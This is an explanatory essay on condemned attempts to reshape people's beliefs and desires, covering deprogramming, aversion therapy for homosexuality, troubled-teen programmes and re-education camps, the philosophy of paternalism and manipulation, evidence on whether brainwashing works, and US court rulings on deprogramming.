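# Deprogramming, Conversion Therapy and Other Condemned Attempts to Reshape What People Want

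## What does it mean to reshape someone's beliefs or desires for their own good?

People who carry out deprogramming, conversion therapy, residential programmes for troubled teenagers and state re-education try to change others' beliefs, loyalties or desires, and say they do it for those people's own good. Deprogrammers, usually hired by relatives, try to make someone renounce a religious or political group, often by abducting and confining them. Conversion therapy is an attempt to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Parents pay the programmes for teenagers, a private and mostly American business known as the troubled teen industry, to change an adolescent's behaviour. In state re-education, a government detains people to change their political or religious convictions. Courts, medical bodies and legislatures have condemned much of this, though not always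 for the same reason.

William Eilers and his wife Sandy belonged to an authoritarian religious group, the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. In August 1982, when Eilers was 24 and on crutches and Sandy was pregnant, relatives and hired deprogrammers seized them as they left a clinic in Winona, Minnesota. The federal judge MacLaughlin (1984) recounted in *Eilers v. Coy* that they carried Eilers to a room with boarded-up windows and handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days. They held him for five and a half days in all, until he jumped from the car taking him to Iowa for further deprogramming and called for help. Sandy stayed with the deprogrammers and had not gone back to the group when the judge wrote.

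In the summer of 1965, Pauline Collier was a psychology student, secretly a lesbian and very unhappy about it. A hospital in Manchester offered her aversion therapy, which tries to attach fear or disgust to whatever the patient desires, and she agreed. In *Aversion therapy*, Collier (2023) describes sitting in front of photographs of half-dressed women and waiting for an electric shock, which she could avoid by pressing a button that replaced the picture with one of a man. She had about twenty sessions.

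Paris Hilton was 16 when strangers pulled her from her bed at night and took her across state lines to the first of four residential facilities. The programmes had promised "healing, growth, and support". In *Paris Hilton Oral Testimony*, Hilton (2024) told a committee of the US Congress that for two years staff did not let her speak or move freely, and that they forced medication on her and sexually abused her. She also said the industry had lied to her parents.

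Omir Bekali, a Kazakh Muslim, spent several weeks in a camp in Xinjiang, in far western China. According to his account in The Christian Science Monitor's *In 're-education' program, China incarcerates thousands of Muslims*, he and the other detainees had to disavow their Islamic beliefs day after day, criticise themselves and their loved ones, and thank the Communist Party.

In all four cases the people in charge described the practice as a benefit. Eilers's captors said in court that they had meant to help him. *Aversion Therapy is “Like A Visit To The Dentist”* (Tatchell, 2016) reports that Hans Eysenck, the best-known public defender of aversion therapy in Britain, told an audience of doctors in 1972 that it was for "the patients' own good". Peter Tatchell, a gay activist who opposed the therapy, had slipped into the lecture. The claim is weakest in the Chinese case. A vice-minister called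 the camps a kind of "campus", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Eat pork, speak Chinese, no beards* (2019), but AP's *‘Thank the Party!’ China tries to brainwash Muslims in camps* lists the official aims as national security and an end to Islamic extremism, which primarily benefit other people.

All four practices also aimed at the mind as well as behaviour. A prison can keep a man away from a mosque without trying to change what he believes about God. The camp tried to make Bekali denounce his own thinking, and the deprogrammers wanted Eilers to give up his faith, not just come home. Healing and growth are also changes in a person, whatever Hilton's two years actually involved.

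### The vocabulary

Philosophers have terms for such cases, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a man smokes, and his sister, who owns the house they live in, wants him to stop.

Paternalism is interfering with people, without their agreement, for their own good. A woman who throws away her brother's cigarettes while he is out, to protect his health, is acting paternalistically. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, attributes the controversy to the use of coercive means for a benevolent end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented (and may not know about it), and the person acting does so only because they believe it will make the other person better off or promote that person's good.

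The four opening cases differ in how well they meet those conditions. Collier at least appeared to consent. The Chinese authorities were aiming at public security. Hilton was a minor, and parents routinely interfere with children for their own good. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, put the burden of proof on anyone who practises paternalism towards an adult of sound mind, but with a child he put it on anyone who objects. Eilers looks like the clearest case, but MacLaughlin left a jury to decide whether the captors had acted out of concern for him or hostility to his group. Concern for the person's own good is often one motive among several, and sometimes people only cite it afterwards.

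Paternalism interferes with autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgement and values. The brother exercises autonomy when he weighs the pleasure of smoking against the risk and makes up his mind, even if he decides badly.

The sister could try to change that decision in several ways. Rational persuasion means giving reasons and leaving the other person to weigh them, as when she shows him the figures on lung cancer and listens to his reply. Coercion means removing options or attaching a penalty that nobody could reasonably expect him to bear. She might threaten to put him out on the street on Friday unless he stops. Deception means planting a belief that the speaker knows to be false, as when she tells him that the doctor saw a shadow on his X-ray. Manipulation means getting round a person's judgement instead of informing it. She might play on his guilt about their mother's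 death, which had nothing to do with tobacco, until he gives up smoking to be rid of the feeling.

Reference works commonly distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, as Todd (2013) does in *Manipulation*, but its exact boundary is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the rival accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Its example of pressure is a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor hides nothing, and the patient may soundly judge that giving in is easier, so defining manipulation as getting round someone's judgement fits this case less well than it fits the case of misplaced guilt. This matters for the practices above because families and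 churches often exert this sort of pressure openly.

Informed consent is agreement by someone who understands what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, and who is free to say no. The brother gives it if he joins a course for smokers after a nurse has told him how often the course fails. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, though they agree much less about which influences count as manipulative.

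The brother may also crave a cigarette and wish that he did not. Harry Frankfurt called this kind of wish, a desire about one's own desires, a second-order desire in a 1971 paper quoted in course notes from Pomona College. He thought that the ability to form such desires was particularly characteristic of human beings. His best-known illustration, described in lecture notes from MIT, compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong for him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Collier's wish to be rid of her attraction to women had the same form as the unwilling addict's wish, but that form does not show where her wish came from or whether granting it would do her any good.

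### What people do, what they believe and what they want

A woman could try to get her brother to stop smoking, to believe that smoking will kill him, or to lose the craving. Any of these can happen without the others. Many smokers accept the medical evidence but keep smoking, and many people who quit years ago would still like a cigarette.

Most standard examples of paternalism concern only what people do. A helmet law, for example, leaves a motorcyclist's love of the wind in his hair unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only when people choose bad means to their own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also stop people from pursuing mistaken or irrational ends. But even strong paternalists, as described here, only stop people from pursuing an end, while conversion therapy and re-education try to remove the end itself so that interference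 is no longer needed.

Collier's account shows how much changing behaviour and changing desire can differ as aims. She had boyfriends before the treatment began and could already behave like a heterosexual, but she could not feel like one. Some of the clinicians noticed the same gap. King, Smith and Bartlett, in *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s*, interviewed 30 professionals who had developed or given such treatments. One psychologist was sure that the treatments had inhibited patients' sexual behaviour but added that "you hadn't put anything in its place". The interviews took place decades after the events, when opinion had turned, so hindsight may have coloured them. Even so, the psychologist granted that the treatment had an effect and doubted that it was the one anyone wanted.

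The methods available also depend on whether the aim is to change a belief or a desire. Evidence can change beliefs, at least some of the time, so a person who wants to change a belief can argue. Argument is much less useful against an attraction, because an attraction is not a mistake about the facts. Eysenck saw this as a reason to use aversion therapy, which in Tatchell's report he recommended for changing emotions that the patient "cannot change … of his own free will". Someone who tries to change a desire directly will therefore tend to use methods other than argument. This does not settle whether every such method is objectionable.

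### Why influence cannot be the whole objection

Parents teach children to enjoy books and to be ashamed of cruelty long before the children can assess an argument for either. Good teachers get pupils to care about things they had never heard of. Friends pass on their tastes and politics. Anyone who condemned all influence on beliefs and desires would have to condemn these too, and would have no account of how people come to have values.

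The rule that only rational persuasion is legitimate does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this conclusion radical and suggests that few people would accept it. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give a smoker no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Asking a bully to imagine being bullied appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact. Some non-rational influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it when they are given the survival rate.

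People constantly shape one another by accident, but that does not make it acceptable to do so on purpose by any available means. The same entry gives the example of a man on a packed underground train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Passengers on such a train cannot help bumping into one another, but he could have avoided that shove.

Therapists are the hardest comparison because their job is to change how people think and feel. A patient with a phobia may face the feared thing in small steps while learning to relax, which can reduce the fear. *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy* (Davison, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) points out that this treatment and aversion therapy were both forms of behaviour therapy, whose principles later became part of cognitive behavioural therapy, now the most widespread talking treatment in Britain. Eysenck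 concluded that aversion therapy raised the same ethical principles as other psychological treatments. He was right that they all try to change what a patient feels, but they may still differ in other ways.

### Five questions for comparing cases

If influence alone does not distinguish the condemned practices, other features must. Most of these can be found by asking who requested the change, how it was made, whether the subject could refuse, who decided what was good for them, and what evidence showed that it worked.

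The first question often has more than one answer. Parents paid for Eilers's abduction, and a state detained Bekali. Collier asked for treatment herself, but only after a friend who had been through it persuaded her to meet the doctors, whose attention flattered her. The neurologist Jules Montague describes another patient, Jeremy Gavins, who was treated at 18 because he had told a teacher that he loved a boy and the headmaster had sent him to a psychiatrist. Treatment described as voluntary could also follow different kinds of pressure. The patients' half of *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s* (2004), a study of 29 people who had undergone such treatments, found that some had chosen treatment over prison, while most had been responding to a mixture of personal and social pressures.

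The methods range from argument to pressure, deception and physical restraint, and one practice may use several. The methods attributed to cults also matter, because deprogrammers justified theirs by the theory that cults brainwash their members.

The person has to be able to refuse at any point, without consequences they can't bear. Collier complained about the man who gave her the shocks and got a different therapist. Eilers's captors had decided beforehand to keep him for a week whether he consented or not. When Bekali refused to take part, he had to stand at a wall for five hours at a time, and a week later he went into solitary confinement and had no food for 24 hours.

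Helping people towards their own ends differs from choosing ends for them in who decides what is good. The people involved can find this difference hard to see. The professionals whom King and colleagues interviewed had rarely questioned the assumption that same-sex attraction was abnormal, and one psychologist recalled that easing patients' social circumstances, while leaving their orientation alone, "hadn't really occurred to any of us". Collier wanted the change as much as her doctors did, but other people had set the options she chose from, and neither of the two men who ran the programme tried to help her accept herself.

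Success is harder to verify for beliefs and desires than for conduct, because reformers mostly have to rely on what subjects report, and subjects may have reasons to lie. After resisting for several days, Eilers apparently pretended to consent and waited for a chance to run. A psychiatrist told King and colleagues that patients whom the courts had sent for treatment "were motivated to say things that weren't actually true". The Manchester team published its results in the *British Medical Journal* in 1967 and counted Collier among the successes. About two decades later, Collier met one of the psychologists who had given her the shocks and told the woman that the shocks had made no difference.

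## Does brainwashing work? Evidence from re-education camps and new religions

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, translating a Chinese colloquialism he had heard from people who had lived through the Communist takeover. Scholars preferred "thought reform" or "coercive persuasion", by which they meant the use of confinement, dependence and group pressure to change beliefs. In popular use, "brainwashing" soon suggested an irresistible power over the mind. People who argue about whether it works often mean different things, usually one of three claims. There is strong evidence for the first, that coercion makes people comply, much less that it leaves them with lasting beliefs, and very little that it takes away their capacity to choose.

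### How Chinese thought reform worked

The Chinese Communists aimed thought reform mainly at their own people, in universities, offices, prisons and special "revolutionary colleges". In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through it, and he drew on these interviews in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Twenty-five were Westerners recently released from Chinese prisons, and about half of these were missionaries. He spent an average of 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals, mostly refugees, many of whom had left because they disliked the programme.

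The official reason for thought reform was that it cured people. In a 1942 speech, Mao Tse-tung compared exposing a person's errors to operating on an appendix, and said that "the entire purpose is to save the person". Party writers held that the old society had left "ideological poisons" in everyone who grew up in it, and officials called some prisons "hospitals for ideological reform". Lifton thought the reformers believed this and saw their methods as therapy, while outsiders saw them as coercion. With the Westerners, the government also wanted to rid the country of non-Communist Western influence. It arrested most of them in 1951, during a campaign against counter-revolutionaries.

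The prisoners described much the same sequence of events, beginning with isolation from anyone who might take their side. Charles Vincent, a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years, spent three and a half years in prison. His captors put him in chains and told him he was not really a doctor and that his profession was a cover for something else. When prisoners insisted they were innocent, interrogators and cellmates called them insincere and increased the pressure. Lifton compares their position to that of a man suddenly shut in a hospital for the criminally insane, where the staff treat his denials as a symptom and every other patient is trying to cure him.

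Interrogators demanded a confession but left the prisoner to work out what he had done. Most prisoners soon invented crimes, and Father Luca, a Catholic priest, came to believe some of his. When officials rejected these stories, prisoners tried confessing everything they could think of, and had to denounce friends and colleagues. They then learned to redescribe real events from "the people's standpoint", so that a casual remark about approaching Communist troops became espionage. Lifton estimated that Luca produced millions of words of self-accusation. Luca's final confession was two short paragraphs about the two crimes that officials had picked for him at the start.

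Kindness usually came when the prisoner was close to collapse. After two months, Vincent's captors took off his chains and became friendly. They still wanted a confession, and he now tried harder to give them one. Another priest went before his judge on Christmas Day and found the room full of sunlight, with cigarettes and tea. The judge told him that his treatment had been "really too bad" and that a good confession would finish his case.

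From then on the prisoner spent much of his time in group study, where cellmates criticised themselves and one another and applied Communist doctrine to their own lives. The criticism often started from the prisoner's own principles. One instructor asked a priest whether he believed people should serve others, and the priest said this was his creed. The instructor asked who had made his bed at the mission, and the priest had to admit that a servant had.

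*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) describes similar tactics used on American civilians whom China imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. Cellmates accused prisoners of selfishness or snobbery, which the prisoners also considered faults. They also treated middle-class birth, which a prisoner could not deny, as guilt in itself. Prisoners who made progress got better conditions and, after months of hostility, some warmth from the people around them.

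### What lasted after release

Almost everyone who came out of prison on the Chinese mainland had made some sort of confession, according to Edgar Schein and colleagues, so there is little doubt that the methods produced compliance, but they produced much less belief. Schein had interviewed American prisoners of war on their way home from Korea in 1953 and concluded that the indoctrination was not very effective. The Chinese had done far better at breaking up the prisoners' social ties, and most of the men who collaborated did so without changing their ideology.

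The civilians were a harder test, because some still insisted on their guilt when they reached Hong Kong. One claimed to have been "absolutely guilty of the crime of espionage", although there was no evidence that any of them had worked for the US government. Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 of these Americans, some three to five years after the experience. They looked for people who had been subjected to the full force of thought reform and had either given in or resisted, so their results cannot show how common either outcome was. Some of those who had come home praising their captors began to reconsider within weeks, others within a year. A very small group kept part of what they had learned, mainly a stronger concern for the underprivileged and a distaste for ambition and money. As far as the researchers could tell, none had transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists.

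Lifton counted one true convert among the 25 Westerners he studied, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and heard of one or two more among scores of other former prisoners. Three or four years after their release, most of his subjects condemned Communism more harshly than they had before their arrest. Simon still praised thought reform, even though his colleagues unanimously opposed him. Lifton attributed this to Simon's lifelong habit of throwing himself wholly into one cause after another. This explanation fits Simon's history, but Lifton arrived at it after the fact.

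Imprisonment had lasting effects even on people it had not converted. One priest, who gave rousing lectures on thought reform, told Lifton that for months after his release every staircase had seemed a wonderful place to jump from. Many of the Westerners also thought they had gained something, and described themselves as more sensitive to other people's feelings.

Schein and colleagues suggest several reasons why some prisoners changed more than others, though with only 15 cases they offer them as hypotheses. People who felt guilty about their privileges were more vulnerable, as were people who had not yet found a cause or a group of their own. Knowing Chinese also made the pressure much harder to bear, as one prisoner found after learning the language in prison, and others protected themselves by "forgetting" theirs. Seeing the Communists commit a single act of brutality before his arrest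 could make a prisoner resistant, because he would never again trust anything they told him. If these observations are right, thought reform depended on things that ordinary persuasion also needs, such as comprehension and some trust in the speaker, so it was not irresistible.

The Chinese results look different. Lifton judged from his informants' accounts that a sizeable number of people aged 15 to 22, perhaps even a majority, became zealous converts during the first wave of thought reform, from 1948 to 1952. Conversion was rarer among older people, and most intellectuals simply adapted. These are impressions gathered from refugees, but refugees had little reason to exaggerate the programme's success. It is harder to know how many of the conversions were due to thought reform, because young Chinese people were also responding to nationalism and the prospect of a career in the new society.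 Unlike the Westerners, they also went on living in a country where everyone around them professed the same beliefs.

In 1956 the premier, Chou En-lai, cited a survey of 141 teachers in higher education in which the share of "progressive elements" had risen from 18% to 41% in six years. The next year the Party invited intellectuals to criticise it, and for about a month they did. A Peking professor called the term thought reform "rather repulsive", and a senior official said that the repeated campaigns had embittered the people they were supposed to win over. The Party then turned on its critics. The criticism suggests that surveys like the one Chou cited partly measured what teachers thought it safe to say, though it does not show what most intellectuals believed.

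Some of the conversions may have been sincere but short-lived. Lifton (1968) later recalled that the Chinese intellectuals he met had gone through a series of beliefs and commitments, each of which they could readily give up for another.

### Other campaigns that claimed to help their subjects

Japanese officials in the 1930s pressed imprisoned Communists to undergo *tenkō* ("change of direction"), which meant renouncing the party and returning to the national community. They relied heavily on appeals to family and country and on the promise of lighter treatment. In 1933 two of the party's leaders, Sano Manabu and Nabeyama Sadachika, renounced it from prison, and hundreds of other prisoners followed. Both men remained anti-Communists after the war, when nobody was forcing them to, while many others went back to the left. The pressure had evidently changed some prisoners' convictions, while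 others had only stopped expressing theirs.

Between 1949 and 1951, the authorities at Pitești prison in Romania used prisoners to torture other prisoners, most of them students, in the name of re-education. The victims had to denounce their families, friends and religion, and then torture newcomers themselves. The Romanian state later tried the prisoners who had led the torture, and in 1954 it executed their chief, Eugen Țurcanu. Pitești shows how far torture can make people act against their own values, but it is very poor evidence about whether their beliefs changed, since anyone who stopped professing the new creed could expect more torture.

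After 1975 the Vietnamese government sent hundreds of thousands of former soldiers and officials of the defeated South to re-education camps. It told many of them to bring supplies for a few weeks, then kept some for more than a decade. They did hard labour, attended political lessons and wrote confessions. Many former detainees later emigrated to the United States. The emigrants were presumably the least persuaded, so they can't represent everyone who passed through the camps. But the length of detention suggests that the government wanted to remove its former enemies from society at least as much as it wanted to change their minds.

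In a white paper of August 2019, the Chinese government described the camps in Xinjiang, where Omir Bekali had to disavow his Islamic beliefs, as centres for "vocational education and training". The government said they taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremism, and that December it announced that all the trainees had graduated. But in August 2022 the UN human rights office found that holding people there amounted to arbitrary detention, that allegations of torture and ill-treatment were credible, and that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might constitute crimes against humanity. It could not confirm that the centres had closed, and in August 2024 it said that many of the laws and policies behind them remained in place.

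A school and a camp may teach the same subjects, so we can't tell from the curriculum which of these accounts is right. Whether people could refuse to attend matters more, and Bekali was punished for refusing to take part, which is hard to reconcile with vocational training. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how many detainees changed their beliefs, because former detainees still in Xinjiang cannot speak freely.

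### From prisons to religious groups

In the 1970s thousands of young Americans joined new religious movements such as the Hare Krishnas and the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. Many of their parents were appalled. The psychologist Margaret Singer and others who worked with former members argued that these groups used isolation, exhaustion, group pressure and induced guilt to achieve what the Chinese had achieved in prisons. Deprogrammers took up the theory. In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that deprogrammers were using his chapter on the features of totalitarian groups, and that cult leaders were studying it too, apparently to show that it did not describe them.

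The theory reached a much wider audience in November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. The British sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) writes in *Religious Movements* that mind control came to seem the only explanation for such an event, and that the public then lumped very different groups together as "cults". Two months after the deaths, pollsters asked Washington residents about several religious movements, including a fictitious one. One in ten claimed to have heard of the fictitious one, and over a quarter disapproved of it.

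The obvious objection is that religious groups seldom lock anyone in. Robbins, in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, pointed out that scholars had developed the idea of coercive persuasion to explain what happened in prisons and prisoner-of-war camps, whereas the new religions had substantial voluntary turnover. He cited a 1979 study in which psychiatrists asked members of the Unification Church about the strongest action anyone had taken to discourage them from leaving, and 97% reported nothing stronger than some disapproval or a little argument. But the study sampled only members, so it would have missed those who had tried hardest to get out.

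According to Robbins, the law professor Richard Delgado answered the objection by arguing that a recruit never has full knowledge and full capacity at the same time. At first he can think clearly, but the group hides its identity and what membership involves. By the time it tells him, tiredness, peer pressure and guilt have weakened his ability to assess what he hears. On this view, the group doesn't need to physically confine the recruit, because deception draws him in and his weakened state keeps him there.

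A court can test half of this argument fairly easily by finding out whether recruiters lied, but the claim about capacity is much harder to establish. In *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, Anthony complained that Delgado had relied on a small minority of experts, popular books by journalists, and often unsworn testimony to a committee of the Vermont senate. Robbins objected that talk of mind control let people imply that converts were mentally incompetent without having to prove it. In a 1977 California case, a clinical psychologist testifying for the parents acknowledged that the traits she saw in converts did not fit any category in the standard diagnostic manual.

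Much of the evidence for brainwashing also came from former members. Barker notes that those who had been deprogrammed gave considerably more damning accounts than those who had left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to see their past that way. Parents may also have sent deprogrammers after the people whom the groups had treated worst.

### Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church

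Barker wanted evidence that did not depend on former members. It took her about two years to get access on her own terms, which were independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random (Barker, 2011). The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also used questionnaires and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists her samples for 1978 and 1979 as 224 British members, 217 people who had attended a London-area workshop and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

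The workshops were the obvious place to look for brainwashing. They typically lasted two days, and according to a 1984 Spectator review of Barker's book, the hosts never left a guest alone and showered everyone with compliments. Barker recorded that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose.

These attentions had only a modest effect. Of the people who went to a two-day workshop, about 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. (Another summary of Barker's figures, for about 1,000 people who attended in 1979, gives 8% and just under 4%.) Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately, since 90% did not join and most of those who did had left within two years.

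Defenders of the theory reply that nobody had claimed a success rate of 100%, and that low recruitment does not show that the people who did join did so freely. They also think that 4% is a lot. At Billy Graham's mass revival meetings, about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those people then went home to their jobs and families, whereas the Unification Church gained full-time workers after a weekend.

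The comparison with Graham is weak, because people who sign up for a two-day workshop have already shown more interest than people who attend a rally. The point about the net is stronger. Barker's figures rule out a technique that overpowers everyone exposed to it, but the fact that 90% went home doesn't show what was happening in the minds of those who stayed. The London workshops may also have been milder than the church's camp at Boonville in California, which critics of the movement regarded as its most systematic and effective recruiting operation.

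Some supporters of the brainwashing theory define mind control by the conditions a group creates, whatever the results, so no recruitment figure could count against it. Others have narrowed the claim. The sociologist Stephen Kent, for example, has argued that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for obtaining them. That version can be tested, and the high drop-out rate counts against it, at least for the Unification Church. Most people who joined left within two years, so most were evidently still able to decide to leave.

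A minority of members may have been unable to choose whether to leave. But long membership is poor evidence of that. People who have given up their job, home and friends for a group may stay simply because they would lose too much by leaving. They are under pressure and may deserve help, but they can still understand the choice. To show that someone had lost the capacity to choose, we would need evidence that he could no longer understand or weigh the reasons for leaving, and neither recruitment rates nor former members' recollections can provide it.

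### How psychologists and courts received the theory

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association set up a task force, chaired by Singer, to report on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, but opponents of the brainwashing theory have often cited the rejection as the profession's verdict against it.

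Courts soon had to decide how to treat expert witnesses who held the theory. David Molko and Tracy Leal sued the Unification Church, alleging that its recruiters in California had hidden who they were until the two were too far under the church's influence to decide freely. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed their fraud claims to go to trial and left the disputed question of whether they had been brainwashed to a jury. The claims depended on the deception, because people who know they are dealing with a church can agree to be exposed to its methods.

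The US government had charged Steven Fishman with mail fraud, and he wanted to plead insanity on the ground that the Church of Scientology had subjected him to thought reform. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in California refused to let Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify to that effect, because scientists had not generally accepted their extension of the theory from prisoners to members of religious groups. Fishman would have had to convince a jury that a religious group had left him unable to appreciate that fraud was wrong, which was much more than Molko had to prove, since Molko could win by showing that recruiters had lied to him and that he had suffered for it.

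## What was deprogramming, and can past manipulation justify it?

Former members such as David Molko could sue a religious group after leaving it. In the 1970s, many parents wanted to remove sons and daughters who did not want to leave such groups, and Ted Patrick offered to do it for a fee. Deprogrammers argued that these converts had never really chosen their religion, so seizing them did not override any choice. Patrick's rough methods make this argument look less plausible than it is, but it fails for reasons mostly unrelated to those methods.

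### Ted Patrick's method

Patrick had left school in the tenth grade and had no training in psychology. In 1971 he was working on community relations for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, when members of a group called the Children of God approached his son. A week later a woman whose son was involved with the group asked Patrick for help. He pretended to join the group to study it, and eventually quit his job to work full time on what he called deprogramming. He believed that recruiters hypnotised people with brain waves from their eyes and fingertips. The psychologists who defended deprogramming relied instead on the research into Chinese prisons.

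The family hired Patrick and often helped him. Drawing on Patrick's own book, Siegel (1978) described in *Deprogramming Religious Cultists* how the team waited until the convert was alone in the street and forced him into a car, or lured him out with a false story about an illness or death in the family. When a young man, Wes Lockwood, broke away from his father and shouted for the police, Patrick squeezed his groin until he doubled over, then pushed him headfirst into the back seat.

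The team took the convert to a room, sometimes on an upper floor, where they had nailed the windows shut, locked the doors and removed the telephones. Patrick chose some of his guards for their size. For days the deprogrammers questioned the convert about the group's theology, pointed out contradictions in it, and talked about the leader's wealth and the parents' grief. They sometimes deprived the convert of food and sleep, and they threatened to hold him forever unless he gave in.

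Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, divided the process into stages. The deprogrammer discredited the leader and contrasted the group's ideals with its conduct, for instance by asking how a man who exploited people could preach love. The convert reached a breaking point, which deprogrammers called "snapping", and began to doubt. He then voiced complaints about the group, and finally began to think like an opponent of it. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for the Cult Awareness Network in the 1980s, later explained that deprogrammers wanted to shock people into thinking again, which is why some of them burned pictures of the leader. She said that beatings, weapons and rape occurred in a minority of cases, and that deprogramming had helped free many people.

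After that the convert usually spent time under supervision, because deprogrammers feared he would slip back into his old loyalty, which they called "floating". Some converts went to Freedom Ranch, a centre in Tucson, Arizona, whose director was a former member of the Unification Church.

Patrick wrote in 1976 that he charged $1,500 on average, mostly for expenses. By 1979 he was quoting $10,000, and in 1980 one couple paid him $27,000. He claimed more than 1,000 deprogrammings by 1976 and more than 2,000 by 1980, though nobody kept an independent count. In 1976 a California court sentenced him to a year in prison for holding a 19-year-old Hare Krishna convert against her will. In 1980 another California court convicted him of conspiracy, kidnapping and false imprisonment for abducting a Tucson waitress, and gave him a second one-year sentence. Judges or juries acquitted him in several other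 cases.

### How parents and deprogrammers used the courts

Parents also looked for a lawful way to do this. In many American states, a court could appoint a guardian or conservator to take charge of an adult who could not manage alone, typically someone old and confused. Spendlove's *Legal Issues in the Use of Guardianship Procedures to Remove Members* describes how parents used these laws to get custody of their adult children and then subjected them to deprogramming. Judges often granted a temporary order after hearing only the parents' side.

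In March 1977 a California judge gave five sets of parents temporary conservatorships over their children, who belonged to the Unification Church and were all over 21. This time the converts had a hearing, which lasted more than two weeks. The law covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The parents' psychiatrist, whose interviews lasted about an hour and a quarter each, reported childlike smiles, a limited vocabulary and a narrow set of answers. One father said his daughter had her own mind but it was "controlled like someone under hypnosis". The converts' experts tested them and found nothing wrong. According to Robbins, the judge did not find any of them mentally incompetent, and appealed instead to the family as "the essence of civilization".

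The California Court of Appeal, in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), set the orders aside for the two converts still contesting them. The other three, including Jacqueline Katz, had recanted and withdrawn from the case. The court gave three reasons. First, the language about artful and designing persons might make sense when someone could lose property, but it was too vague to apply to ideas, because everyone constantly encounters such people in advertising and sales. Second, an adult could lose her liberty for treatment only if she was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for her own food, clothing or shelter, and only with the safeguards of mental health law. Third, a judge who asks whether faith or coercion has changed someone's life can hardly avoid judging the faith. The court wrote that accepting less would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

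New York's legislature then passed bills to allow court-ordered deprogramming, in 1980 and again in 1981. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both.

Deprogrammers without a court order could still plead necessity, the defence that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. In 1974 a federal judge in Seattle acquitted Patrick of kidnapping Kathe Crampton, a member of a commune called the Love Family, and compared him to someone who runs into the road to save a child from traffic. Robbins objected that this defence let lawyers present a group's beliefs and rituals to jurors, who could then rely on their own religious prejudices to decide whether the abduction was justified.

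The Minnesota Supreme Court was even more lenient in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Susan Peterson, a 21-year-old student, had resisted her deprogrammers for about three days, apparently cooperated for another thirteen, and then returned to her group. The court held that if parents believe a cult has impaired their adult child's judgement, and the child at some point assents to what they are doing, the child cannot sue them for false imprisonment. Under this rule, captors could excuse their use of force by pointing to the consent it had produced.

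Judge MacLaughlin refused to extend the rule to William Eilers, who had only pretended to consent. He also rejected the necessity defense. He held that people who confine someone to prevent harm must reasonably believe that physical injury is imminent, use the least restrictive means available, and hold the person only for as long as it takes to reach the proper authorities. Eilers's captors had held him for more than five days and never tried to hand him over to anyone.

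### The Jason Scott verdict and exit counselling

Jason Scott, who was 18, belonged to a Pentecostal church in Washington state. His mother had left the church and believed that a pastor had behaved inappropriately towards one of Scott's younger brothers. She rang the Cult Awareness Network, the leading American anti-cult organisation, where a volunteer referred her to the deprogrammer Rick Ross. In January 1991 Ross's assistants wrestled Scott to the ground, handcuffed him, gagged him with duct tape and drove him to a beach house with straps across the windows. According to Scott, Ross spent five days attacking his beliefs and told him he would go free only when he gave them up. After four days Scott faked tears and remorse. Ross took everyone out to dinner to celebrate, and Scott slipped away from the table and called the police.

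A criminal jury acquitted Ross because prosecutors had not proved that he took part in restraining Scott. But Scott also sued, and in 1995 a civil jury awarded him $875,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.5 million against Ross and $1 million against the Cult Awareness Network. The network went bankrupt the following year, and a lawyer who belonged to the Church of Scientology bought its name and telephone number.

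Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, was a Scientologist, and the defendants portrayed themselves as victims of his agenda. Scientology did gain from the network's collapse. But Scott had still been abducted, and the trial judge remarked that none of the defendants seemed able to appreciate how malicious their conduct had been.

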